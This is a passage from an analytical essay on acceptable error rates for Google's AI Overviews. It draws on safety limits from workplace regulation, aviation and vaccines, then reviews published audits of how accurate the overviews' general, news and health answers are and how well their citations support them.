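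In all but exceptional cases, HSE's upper limit also applies however large the benefits are. The formula for a tolerable error rate has no such limit. Suppose overviews about medicines help 9,999 readers a little and seriously endanger one, whose kidney disease the answers don't take into account. If the small benefits add up to more than the expected harm, the answers are acceptable under the formula, but a limit on individual risk might rule them out.

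HSE writes that in practice "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. Public reaction to particular accidents often influences regulation more than average risks do. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for providers of adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. HSE has a separate limit of one in 5,000 years for accidents at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people at once.

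### Aircraft failures graded by severity

Aircraft regulators set their limits by the severity of a failure, regardless of whether people chose the risk. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, gives these limits as probabilities.

| Severity of the failure | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
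|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion is based partly on rough estimates and a convenient assumption. In the 1960s, British officials certifying the Concorde supersonic airliner estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible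 catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. Regulators have kept the number because aircraft designed under it have been safe enough in service.

Aviation safety limits are extremely strict, even though passengers choose to fly and participants in the 2013 survey rated flying as fairly voluntary. Passengers cannot inspect the hydraulics, and they can do little about a failure in the air. Aviation is therefore a good counterexample to the view that consent justifies a lax limit. Consent doesn't justify one for chatbots either when people choose to open them but can't tell when they are wrong.

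In addition to setting probability limits, the FAA generally prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers must also check that failures they treat as independent really are. An AI answer about a drug dose often falls short of this standard, because one mistake by the model is enough to mislead a reader who doesn't check. A second model could review the answer before it appears, but if both models learned from the same bad web pages, they may well make the same mistake.

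If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA also requires the manufacturer to calculate its probability for landings rather than average it over the whole flight. A search company that followed this rule would report its error rate for high-stakes questions separately.

The FAA sets no probability limit under this rule for some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting. Evacuations happen for so many different reasons that nobody can calculate how likely each scenario is, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The consequences of wrong answers are at least as hard to predict as evacuations, so these requirements are a more useful precedent for AI Overviews than the one-in-a-billion limit.

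### Tests and vaccines for healthy people

Medicine has a similar distinction between helping people who ask and approaching people who haven't asked. The British epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland argued in 1971 that when a patient asks a doctor for help, the doctor can only do what current knowledge allows. But a doctor who invites healthy people for screening, they wrote, should have conclusive evidence that it will help a good share of them.

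Arithmetic is another reason for a stricter standard. Most people who go to a doctor with symptoms have something wrong, and an imperfect test or a risky drug may still be their best option. In a healthy population, any one disease is rare, so a test that works well in a clinic can produce mostly false alarms. Healthy people also have less to gain. A vaccine exposes every recipient to the risk of side effects but benefits only those who would otherwise have caught the disease.

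The withdrawal of RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, shows how strict the safety standard for healthy infants can be. American regulators licensed it in August 1998 to prevent the severe diarrhoea that rotavirus causes. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who did not get the vaccine, a difference that could easily have been chance. Doctors reported more cases once the vaccine was in general use, and in July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending it. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001, Murphy and colleagues estimated that the vaccine caused one additional case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and later estimates settled at around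 one in 10,000.

The United States has about four million births a year, so a risk of one in 10,000 would mean about 400 additional cases a year, most of them treatable. Rotavirus at that time put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed between 20 and 60. On those figures, the vaccine might well have done more good than harm, but few American children died of rotavirus, and a vaccine that injured healthy babies could have damaged confidence in all other vaccines.

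The balance was very different in poor countries, where rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year. These countries lost the vaccine too, and no replacement was widely licensed internationally until about 2006. The value of the fallback, v in the formula, was low for these children because many had no good treatment. A limit that was defensible in the United States was probably much too strict for them. An error limit for AI answers could likewise be much too strict in languages with few reliable web pages.

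Regulators accepted some risk from the next vaccines. RotaTeq and Rotarix each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. Later monitoring linked both vaccines to the same complication, at a rate between one in 100,000 and one in 20,000 American infants, and both stayed in use.

### Earthquake and blood-pressure alerts

Phones and watches already give their owners warnings they did not request, and some of these warnings have published error rates. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in many phones to detect an earthquake and warn people before the shaking reaches them. The alerts are on by default in the countries where Google offers them, and users can turn them off.

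Google's researchers and their academic colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that Google's earthquake alert system had sent alerts for 1,279 events up to March 2024. Three were false alarms, two caused by thunderstorms and one by an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once, so 99.8% of the events were real earthquakes. Alerts were somewhat less accurate for individuals, because a real earthquake may be too weak to feel where they are. Of the recipients who answered a survey, 85% had felt shaking.

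The number of false alerts does not measure how many earthquakes the system missed. In February 2023 it badly underestimated the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey, the first of two large ones, and sent only 469 of its most urgent warnings. The BBC reported in 2025 that about 10 million people had been close enough to receive one. Google changed the algorithm afterwards. It also switched the alerts off in Brazil in February 2025 after a false alarm woke people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro.

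Users have to opt in to Apple's hypertension notifications, introduced for the Apple Watch in September 2025, by setting them up in the Health app. The watch looks for signs of high blood pressure in 30 days of data from its heart sensor. In Apple's validation study of about 2,000 people, it notified 41.2% of those who had hypertension and 7.7% of those who did not. The predictive value depends on how common undiagnosed hypertension is among users. The base rates below are illustrative, with the lower one for a fairly young group and the higher one for an older group, each of 10,000 people.

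| | 15% have hypertension | 45% have hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notifications | 618 of 1,500 | 1,854 of 4,500 |
| False notifications | 655 of 8,500 | 424 of 5,500 |
| Cases missed | 882 | 2,646 |
| Notifications that are correct | 49% | 81% |

About half of the notifications in the younger group would be wrong, compared with 0.2% of the earthquake alerts. This looks like a stricter standard for the default feature, but two products are too few to establish a rule, and there are other explanations. Earthquakes leave a clear signal in thousands of phones at once, whereas a watch has to infer blood pressure indirectly. False alarms also have different consequences. Apple tells notified users to measure their blood pressure with a cuff for a week, which is a cheap and reliable check. A person who hears an earthquake alarm at night has a few seconds to act and no time to verify it.

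Both companies seem to have accepted many misses to limit false alarms. Someone who gets no notification is usually no worse off than before she had the feature, unless she takes the silence to mean she is healthy. This risk is smaller when a search engine shows no overview, because hardly anyone would take that as an answer.

### Applying these limits to AI answers

HSE's numbers can, in theory, be converted into a limit per answer. If two billion people share Google's estimated 685 billion overviews a year equally, each person sees about 340. A yearly risk of death of one in a million would correspond to one death in 340 million overviews. The earlier example of one death in 100 million overviews gives a yearly risk of 3.4 in a million per person, which is slightly too high to be broadly acceptable but well within the tolerable range.

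Even one death in 340 million overviews would mean 2,000 deaths a year among two billion people, and probably no government would call that broadly acceptable. HSE notes that a low average risk can still be unacceptable because of its total across the population. Scale can therefore change what the public will tolerate without changing the formula's limit.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody could tell whether Google was meeting such a limit. Britain counts deaths at work, and aircraft makers record failures and flight hours, but death certificates don't record what the person had read in a search engine. Most harm from wrong answers is less serious and more varied than death, such as a wasted journey, a bad purchase or a false belief about a neighbour, and no register covers it. Exposure is uncertain too, because some people scroll past an overview and others act on it. The probabilities used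 in these fields therefore can't simply be copied.

Limits graded by severity do carry over to AI answers, because the formula also becomes stricter roughly in proportion to the harm once the harm is large. The FAA's limits become a hundred times stricter with each step from minor to catastrophic, which would be about right if each class of failure were a hundred times worse than the last. A search company could sort questions by their worst plausible consequence, although it would sometimes guess wrong. For example, "How long does cooked rice keep" is a minor question for most people but a more serious one for somebody cooking for a patient with a weak immune system.

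There is also a good case for a stricter limit when an answer goes to everyone, including children and the ill. HSE's factor of ten is the clearest numerical precedent, and it is larger than the factor of two to three and a half that resulted from differences in checking in the earlier examples. But HSE set it by judgement, and for deaths, so it is weak evidence that an AI Overview should be exactly ten times as accurate as a chatbot. A Google user has also chosen to ask a question, though not to ask an AI, so her degree of choice is somewhere between that of the patient and that of the healthy person invited for screening.

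Monitoring after release is the practice most worth copying. The trials of the RotaShield vaccine were too small to establish its risk, and the danger became clear only because doctors could connect a sick infant with a recent vaccination. Google can record which overviews it showed but usually can't see what happened to the people who read them. Anyone bringing a product liability claim would also struggle to link an injury to an answer. Outsiders can at least check whether the answers are right.

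## Audits of answers to general questions

Two large audits since October 2025 have checked Google's AI Overviews on general questions. In one, about 9% of the overviews gave a wrong answer. In the other, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. These figures measure different things, and neither is quite the error rate an ordinary user encounters.

### The Oumi audit

The *New York Times* commissioned the first audit from Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models. Oumi's program entered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google and saved each overview with the text it linked to. The program ran in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare each overview with the benchmark's answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the linked text supported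 each claim.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews that answered the question correctly | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews not fully backed by their links | 37% | 56% |

The share of wrong answers fell from 15% in October to 9% in February, but the links became less useful for checking the answers. Oumi reports that 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported by their links. The October share was about 54%, calculated from that month's figures.

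Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, and did not check the rest of the text for errors. An overview with the right date and a false sentence about the background would pass. The 9% therefore includes only wrong main answers and leaves out errors in the surrounding text.

Some of the errors came from web sources, while others occurred even though Google had found a correct source. The Decoder describes an overview that gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. In another case, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still told the user that there was no record of his induction.

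### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson, quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, said that the study "has serious holes". Google objects that the benchmark is full of errors, that it doesn't reflect what people search for, and that one AI graded another.

The first complaint is right but explains only part of the result. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, it estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. If the overviews answered all of those correctly and Oumi marked them wrong, the true accuracy in February was about 94%, and 6% of answers were still wrong. Google prefers its own version, a fact-checked selection of about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

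The effect of unrepresentative questions is harder to judge, and the error rate on everyday searches could be higher or lower than 9%. OpenAI kept a question only if it had caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to make something up, so the set is harder than a random sample of factual questions. But those older models were answering from memory, whereas an AI Overview can draw on web pages. OpenAI also required each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Real searches are often vague, concern very recent events, or rest on a false assumption, which gives a system more ways to go wrong. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's point "somewhat valid" but defended testing through the ordinary search page as the only option outsiders have.

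The complaint about the AI grader is weak for judgements of accuracy but stronger for judgements of whether a source supports a claim. Checking an overview against a known answer such as "1986" is easy, and a recent model should seldom get it wrong. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgement, and Oumi checked its graders by hand on only a small sample. In 25 accurate overviews, it found that HallOumi produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

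The limited text given to HallOumi++ is a bigger problem. Google's links usually lead to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the claims with that passage instead of the whole page. A claim supported elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Google may use text outside the linked passages, or pages that it doesn't show at all. From a reader's point of view, the measure is still fair, since few people will search a long page for a sentence that the link didn't take them to.

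Longer answers could also explain some of the rise from 37% to 56%. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an overview with five claims has a 59% chance of being fully supported, and one with eight claims has a 43% chance. If Gemini 3 writes longer overviews than Gemini 2 did, more of them will contain an unsupported claim even if each claim is just as likely to be supported as before.

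With these corrections, Oumi's audit suggests that between 6% and 9% of overviews gave a wrong answer to hard factual questions in February 2026. The improvement since October is more certain than the error rate for either month, because Oumi used the same questions and graders both times. The method may have made Google look worse. When no overview appeared, the program tried again several times, a minute apart, so it may have collected answers that Google would usually withhold.

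The figure is also dated, because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, after both this audit and the one by Xu and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.5, already guessed much less often. The Decoder reports that its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3's in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. Overviews are probably more accurate now than in February, but a model that guesses less when tested alone doesn't necessarily produce correspondingly fewer wrong overviews.

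### Unsupported claims in trending searches

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising searches, to avoid an artificial set of questions. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 queries from a server in Virginia and received 7,583 overviews. The sample was still biased, because just over half of the queries were about sport and only 278 were about health. They used Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, to split the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model could check 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews.

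| Result of the check | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page has 2023) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
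| Not addressed by any cited page | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows make up the 11%. Only the 4.1% in the third and fourth rows conflict with a cited page. Most of the rest are like the claim about Coachella, which may well be true even though none of the cited pages mentions AXS. A claim can also be false when the cited pages fully support it, like the advice to put glue on pizza. The 11% therefore measures how far readers can rely on the links to check an overview. Measuring how many claims are false would require a separate check of each claim against the facts.

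The method also inflates the 11%. Xu and colleagues could not collect the text of social media pages, which made up about 14% of the citations, so claims based on a YouTube video or a Facebook post looked unsupported. Of the claims that were contradicted or not addressed, 60% came from overviews with at least one such citation. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather claims could also look unsupported because forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, matched their sources.

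The grading seems sound. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In a check of 100 overviews, however, the model's lists of claims left out about 17% of the facts, which could be better or worse supported than the rest.

Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims, which is this audit's closest measure of how often claims were false. The true rate could be lower, because some of the cited pages may be wrong, or higher, because some of the claims that the pages didn't address must also be false. The 2,609 contradicted claims appeared in at most 35% of the overviews, and in fewer if some overviews contained more than one.

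Unsupported claims seem to cluster in some overviews. An overview contained about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims had been scattered at random, only about 22% of 13-claim overviews would have had none, but 42% of the actual overviews had none. Differences in length explain some of this gap, because short overviews contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. The rest of the gap suggests that errors within an answer are not independent.

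Oumi found that 67% of claims were supported, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' audit. Much of the difference probably comes from the comparison with whole pages instead of linked passages, and some may come from SimpleQA's obscure subjects. Still, the two audits found similar shares of overviews that the links did not fully support, with 56% of the correct overviews in Oumi's sample and 58% of all overviews in the other. Someone who tries to verify a whole overview from its links will therefore usually fail.

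### Whether overviews cite better websites

Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using a score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) had found the opposite in 2.8 million search results collected in 2024 and 2025. AI answers cited more low-credibility websites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search did.

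The choice of links to compare the overviews with matters much more than the choice of rating, which doesn't explain the disagreement. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. When Xu and colleagues repeated their own analysis with those ratings, the overviews still scored higher than the links.

| Ordinary links in the comparison | Average for the overview's sources | Average for the ordinary links |
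|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| First three | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| First ten | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Whole first page | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Half of all first-page links led to social media, video sites and forums, which evidently lower the average credibility of links further down the page. People look mainly at the top, where the ordinary links are slightly more credible than the overview's sources. The two studies also used different searches, and Google changed its models between them, so each could be right about its own sample. Many websites have no rating, including the National Football League's official site, which matters because much of the sample is about sport.

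The relevant comparison for a tolerable error rate is the top search results, because readers rely on them when Google shows no overview. On this evidence, those results are at least as credible as the overview's own sources. More credible sources would not solve the problem of unsupported claims, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of the support for the claims.

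### How often overviews appear

Aral and colleagues found overviews on 67% of American searches in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. In the trending searches of 2026, the figure was only 13.7%. The difference comes mostly from the kinds of search in the two samples, since Google is unlikely to have cut overviews back that far.

Aral and colleagues drew 11,372 queries from nine collections. About 89% came from three collections made up mainly of questions, including one from the question-and-answer site Quora. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, of which fewer than 8% were questions and many were just the names of teams or celebrities. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of the questions in the trending sample and 9.5% of the other searches. At those rates, a sample with 89% questions would have an overall rate of about 58%, which is most of the way to 67%.

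The wording of a search also affects whether an overview appears. Overviews appeared on 84% of searches that began with "how", 48% of those that began with "who", and 39% of non-question searches of six or more words. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who type full questions may know less about the subject and depend more on the answer. If so, overviews appear most often for the people least able to notice a mistake.

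Neither sample has the same mix of searches as Google's real traffic, so any estimate of total errors is uncertain. The earlier figure of about 7 million wrong overviews an hour was based on overviews appearing for 13.7% of searches. If a quarter of all searches were questions, the rates Xu and colleagues measured would mean that overviews appear for about 23% of searches and that about 12 million an hour are wrong.

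Activation rates are also the best evidence outsiders have of when Google withholds an answer. In the trending searches, overviews appeared on 7.5% of political queries, consistent with Google's stated caution, but on 27% of health queries. Across the 19 categories, overviews were slightly more common where their claims were better supported, but the correlation was weak (0.31) and could easily be due to chance. If Google showed answers only above a confidence threshold, one might expect a clearer pattern, but 19 categories are too few to rule out such a threshold.

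Google's policy can also change without notice. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in the autumn of 2024 and from August to November 2025, and found that the share of Covid searches with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. They link the rise to President Trump's order of January 2025 against government pressure on platforms over misinformation. Their data cannot show whether the change came "almost overnight", as they write, because they collected none between the two periods. Overviews became more common on every subject, and Google may simply have become more confident in them. But the rise was far larger for Covid than for any other subject, so a deliberate change of policy is plausible. Only half of the Covid answers displayed any references, compared with 92% of the others.

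### Ordinary search as a baseline

The best available comparison between AI answers and ordinary search results comes from China. For *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), Liu, Feng and colleagues took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from search logs, more than half about health. Between January and March 2026, they put these questions to three search engines (Baidu, the Chinese version of Bing, and Sogou), to those sites' AI summaries, and to three chatbot models without web access.

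Ordinary search returns a list of pages rather than an answer, so the researchers simulated two readers. The "lazy" reader accepts the first page that gives a clear yes or no. The "diligent" reader takes the majority answer from the first three such pages. The table shows the results for the lazy reader and for the AI summaries.

| | Right | Wrong | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, ordinary results | 71.8% | 23.7% | 4.5% |
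| Baidu, AI summary | 58.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Bing, ordinary results | 68.7% | 23.5% | 7.8% |
| Bing, AI summary | 61.3% | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| Sogou, ordinary results | 61.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Sogou, AI summary | 56.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% |

The search results and the summaries were both right about 74% or 75% of the time when they gave a clear answer. The summaries misled readers slightly less often because they gave clear answers less often. On Baidu, a reader who relied on the summary instead of the links would get 13.4 fewer right answers and 3 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about four and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. For Bing, the ratio is about three. In practice, the loss of right answers would be smaller, because a reader who gets no clear answer from the summary can still open the links.

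These results weaken the case for a much stricter limit on default answers, at least for people who would otherwise believe the first page they open. They don't show that a summary is as good as a careful search, because the simulated reader believes every page, including those that look like advertisements, which a real reader can ignore. 74% is also a poor result for both, since always answering "yes" would have scored 69%.

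All nine systems did much better when the correct answer was "yes". The lazy reader of search results was right on more than 88% of "yes" questions but on only 32% to 45% of "no" questions. The AI summaries were right on more than 82% of "yes" questions and fewer than 60% of "no" questions. Consulting three pages instead of one hardly helped with the "no" questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages support a claim more readily than they refute one. For example, a medical page that lists the real causes of arthritis may never mention knuckles, so a reader asking "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" skips it and believes the first page that repeats the myth. For the AI systems, a second cause may be a tendency to agree with whatever the question assumes.

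However, the method may exaggerate the gap. The models that graded the search results were instructed not to infer anything a page left unstated, so they would have set aside pages that a person would read as a "no". Errors in the answer key also affect the smaller group's score more. If the key were wrong on 5% of all questions, about 430 of the 3,780 "no" questions would really be "yes" questions, and a system that answered every question correctly would lose 11 percentage points on that group.

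Even so, the gap is probably real, because it appears in all nine systems and the researchers graded the chatbots differently, by asking them for a plain yes or no. The gap matters for safety because many dangerous searches are yes-or-no questions. People who ask whether they can take two medicines together, or whether a mushroom is edible, need a reliable "no" much more than a reliable "yes", so an audit should report the two error rates separately.

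### Tests of opt-in assistants

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. It found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

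Comparing the 20% with Oumi's 9% means little, because news changes by the hour while SimpleQA's answers are fixed. The journalists also graded whole answers, while Oumi graded only the fact that the question asked for. The assistants were the free versions from mid-2025, several generations behind today's. The broadcasters' grades call for some caution because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for their audience, although they know the news stories better than most graders would. Assistants had already improved by then, as the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC test published in February 2025 to 37% in the BBC's share of the later study.

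The assistants in these tests almost never declined to answer. In the broadcasters' study they did so for about 0.5% of the questions. Aral and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT's search function to identify the sources of 200 quotations. It was confidently wrong about 146 of them. In the centre's 2025 follow-up, AI search engines identified the wrong source 60% of the time, and the worst of them, Grok, did so 94% of the time. The quotations were a demanding test of one narrow skill, and the products have changed since, but a system that could reliably detect when it was likely to be wrong would have declined far more often.

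None of this shows that default features are less accurate than the assistants people choose to open. Liu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they put the same questions to both. When the chatbot models gave a clear answer, they were right 73% to 79% of the time, compared with about 74% for the AI summaries. The chatbot models gave no clear answer 24% to 57% of the time, more often than any of the summaries did. But they had no web access, which most assistants now have.

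### Consistency across repeated questions

The error rates in these audits are averages, so they don't show whether a system gets the same question right every time. The Decoder notes that identical searches a few seconds apart can produce different overviews. A single test may therefore record a right answer that the next user won't get.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a group.

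The 86% does not mean that 14% of the answers were wrong, because being right several times in a row is harder than being right once. A system with 97% accuracy and random errors would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The single-try figure is still the right one for deciding whether to show an answer, because each reader sees one answer. Consistency matters more to someone who regularly asks similar questions. If she checks the first few answers and finds them right, she may trust the next one, even though a small change in wording can make it wrong.

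The test also has limits as evidence about search. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which makes the set harder than it looks, much as with SimpleQA. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most AI Overviews answer typed questions. On the other hand, the five best models may be better than the ones search engines use, because a search engine has to answer quickly and cheaply. According to The Decoder, Google was probably running a smaller, less capable version of Gemini 3 in Search during Oumi's second round. In the new test, the consistency scores of twelve selected models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including faster and smaller ones, ranged from 92% down to 19%.

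Auditors could account for inconsistent answers by repeating each search several times, on different days and in different words. This would hardly change the average error rate, but it would separate questions that a system always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally. Google could correct or block consistently wrong answers once somebody reported them. Occasional errors are harder to fix, because a reviewer who repeats the search to investigate a complaint may see a correct answer.

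## Audits of answers to health and children's questions

An average error rate gives equal weight to an overview with the wrong opening year for a museum, which does hardly any damage, and one with bad advice about a drug, which can put someone in hospital. Audits of health questions and of searches from children's accounts show how much the average can hide.

### Health answers graded against physicians' criteria

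The largest audit of medical overviews is *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench between 16 and 18 September 2026 and received an overview for 96.4% of them. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots. Physicians had written criteria for each conversation, typically about a dozen, which add points for what a good answer should say and subtract points for what it should not. For one conversation, explaining that antibiotics do not treat viruses earns 7 points. For another, telling a patient to double her dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one loses 8. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each overview met.

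| Measure | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% | 3,016 overviews |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% | 2,922 overviews |
| Passed a general check for false statements | 93.4% | 861 overviews |
| Contained an inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had anticipated | 22.2% | 2,065 overviews |
| Urged emergency care when appropriate | 94.9% | 413 overviews |
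| Cited statements that the cited page supports (estimate) | 56.7% | 12,175 statements |

The answers scored 54.2% for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and false statements for 11%, or roughly 5 of the 46 points. The score therefore does not mean that 46% of the statements were false.

The gap between the two checks for errors is more worrying. About 7% of overviews failed the grader's general check for false statements, but 22.2% failed its check for a particular mistake that a physician had warned about, as did 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. One such mistake was recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general accuracy audit could easily miss this advice because it sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know the drug.

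The 22.2% applies only to questions for which physicians had named a mistake to avoid. It comes to about 458 overviews, or 13% of those graded. The true share could be higher, because overviews can also contain mistakes that nobody anticipated.

### A child's head injury

In one HealthBench question, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head. Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues use this as an example of an unsupported claim, because none of the pages the overview cited for this instruction contained it.

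The instruction to keep the child awake is also out of date. Doctors now generally let a child who seems well after a minor bump go to sleep, as long as an adult checks on the child and knows the danger signs, such as repeated vomiting, a seizure or difficulty waking. Keeping a tired child up for a few hours is usually harmless, but exhaustion can look like the drowsiness a parent should watch for. A parent might also assume that a child who is awake is fine, and put off calling for help.

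Suppose physicians score such an answer using these invented criteria: 8 points for listing the danger signs, 5 for saying when to call a doctor, and a deduction of 6 for advice to keep the child awake. An overview that says when to call but omits the danger signs earns 5 of 13 points, or 38%, even if every sentence in it is true. If it also advises keeping the child awake, it scores −1.

A parent who opens the links to check this advice will find nothing about it. She might distrust the advice, or assume she missed it on one of the pages. Either way, she has spent several minutes checking when she wanted to know whether to call for help.

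### Citations and accuracy

To check the citations, Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of Oumi's HallOumi model. It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. In a sample of 100 statements it agreed with human readers on 81, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the human had found support that the model missed. It recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. A standard correction for imperfect screening tests therefore raises the estimate to

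(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%.

The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. A further 4,996 factual statements had no citation. With those included, about 40% of the factual statements that the researchers could classify had a supporting citation.

This is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches. The health questions were harder, but the tests also differed. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview.

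Better citations might not make the answers more accurate. How well an overview's citations supported it had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without sources scored 40%, about the same as the 39% for those with sources. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mostly from its training, or may find citations only after writing the answer. Readers therefore can't treat links as a sign that medical advice is right, and a regulator would need separate limits for false claims and unsupported ones.

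### Weaknesses of the health audit

Few people type anything like HealthBench's chatbot conversations into Google, but this explains little of the poor result. The questions had a median length of 31 words, and for conversations with several turns, the researchers joined all the user's messages into one long search. On 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer, the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, compared with 39.3% for the full set.

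The completeness score is probably too harsh. Physicians wrote the criteria with chatbot answers in mind, and overviews are shorter, averaging 283 words. A search engine might reasonably give a brief answer and leave the detail to the links. Omitting a danger sign is a serious fault at any length, but the score doesn't distinguish it from omitting a detail few readers would need.

The AI grader is a bigger concern for the 22.2%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against physicians' judgements, slightly better than the physicians' 0.68 against one another. But that comparison covered only 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. The anticipated mistakes came from criteria written for single conversations, and the researchers had no physicians' grades for those. If an overview had two such criteria and the grader wrongly saw a match 3% of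 the time, about 6% of overviews with neither mistake would count as harmful. Correcting for an error of that size would lower the 22.2% considerably, but most of it would remain.

The most important gap for setting a tolerable error rate is the lack of a baseline. The researchers rated the credibility of the top five ordinary results but did not grade those pages against the physicians' criteria. A reader who opens one hospital page might also miss most of the points. In the Chinese comparison by Liu and colleagues, where more than half the questions concerned health, AI summaries and ordinary results were about equally accurate when they gave a clear answer.

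### Riskier questions and missing sources

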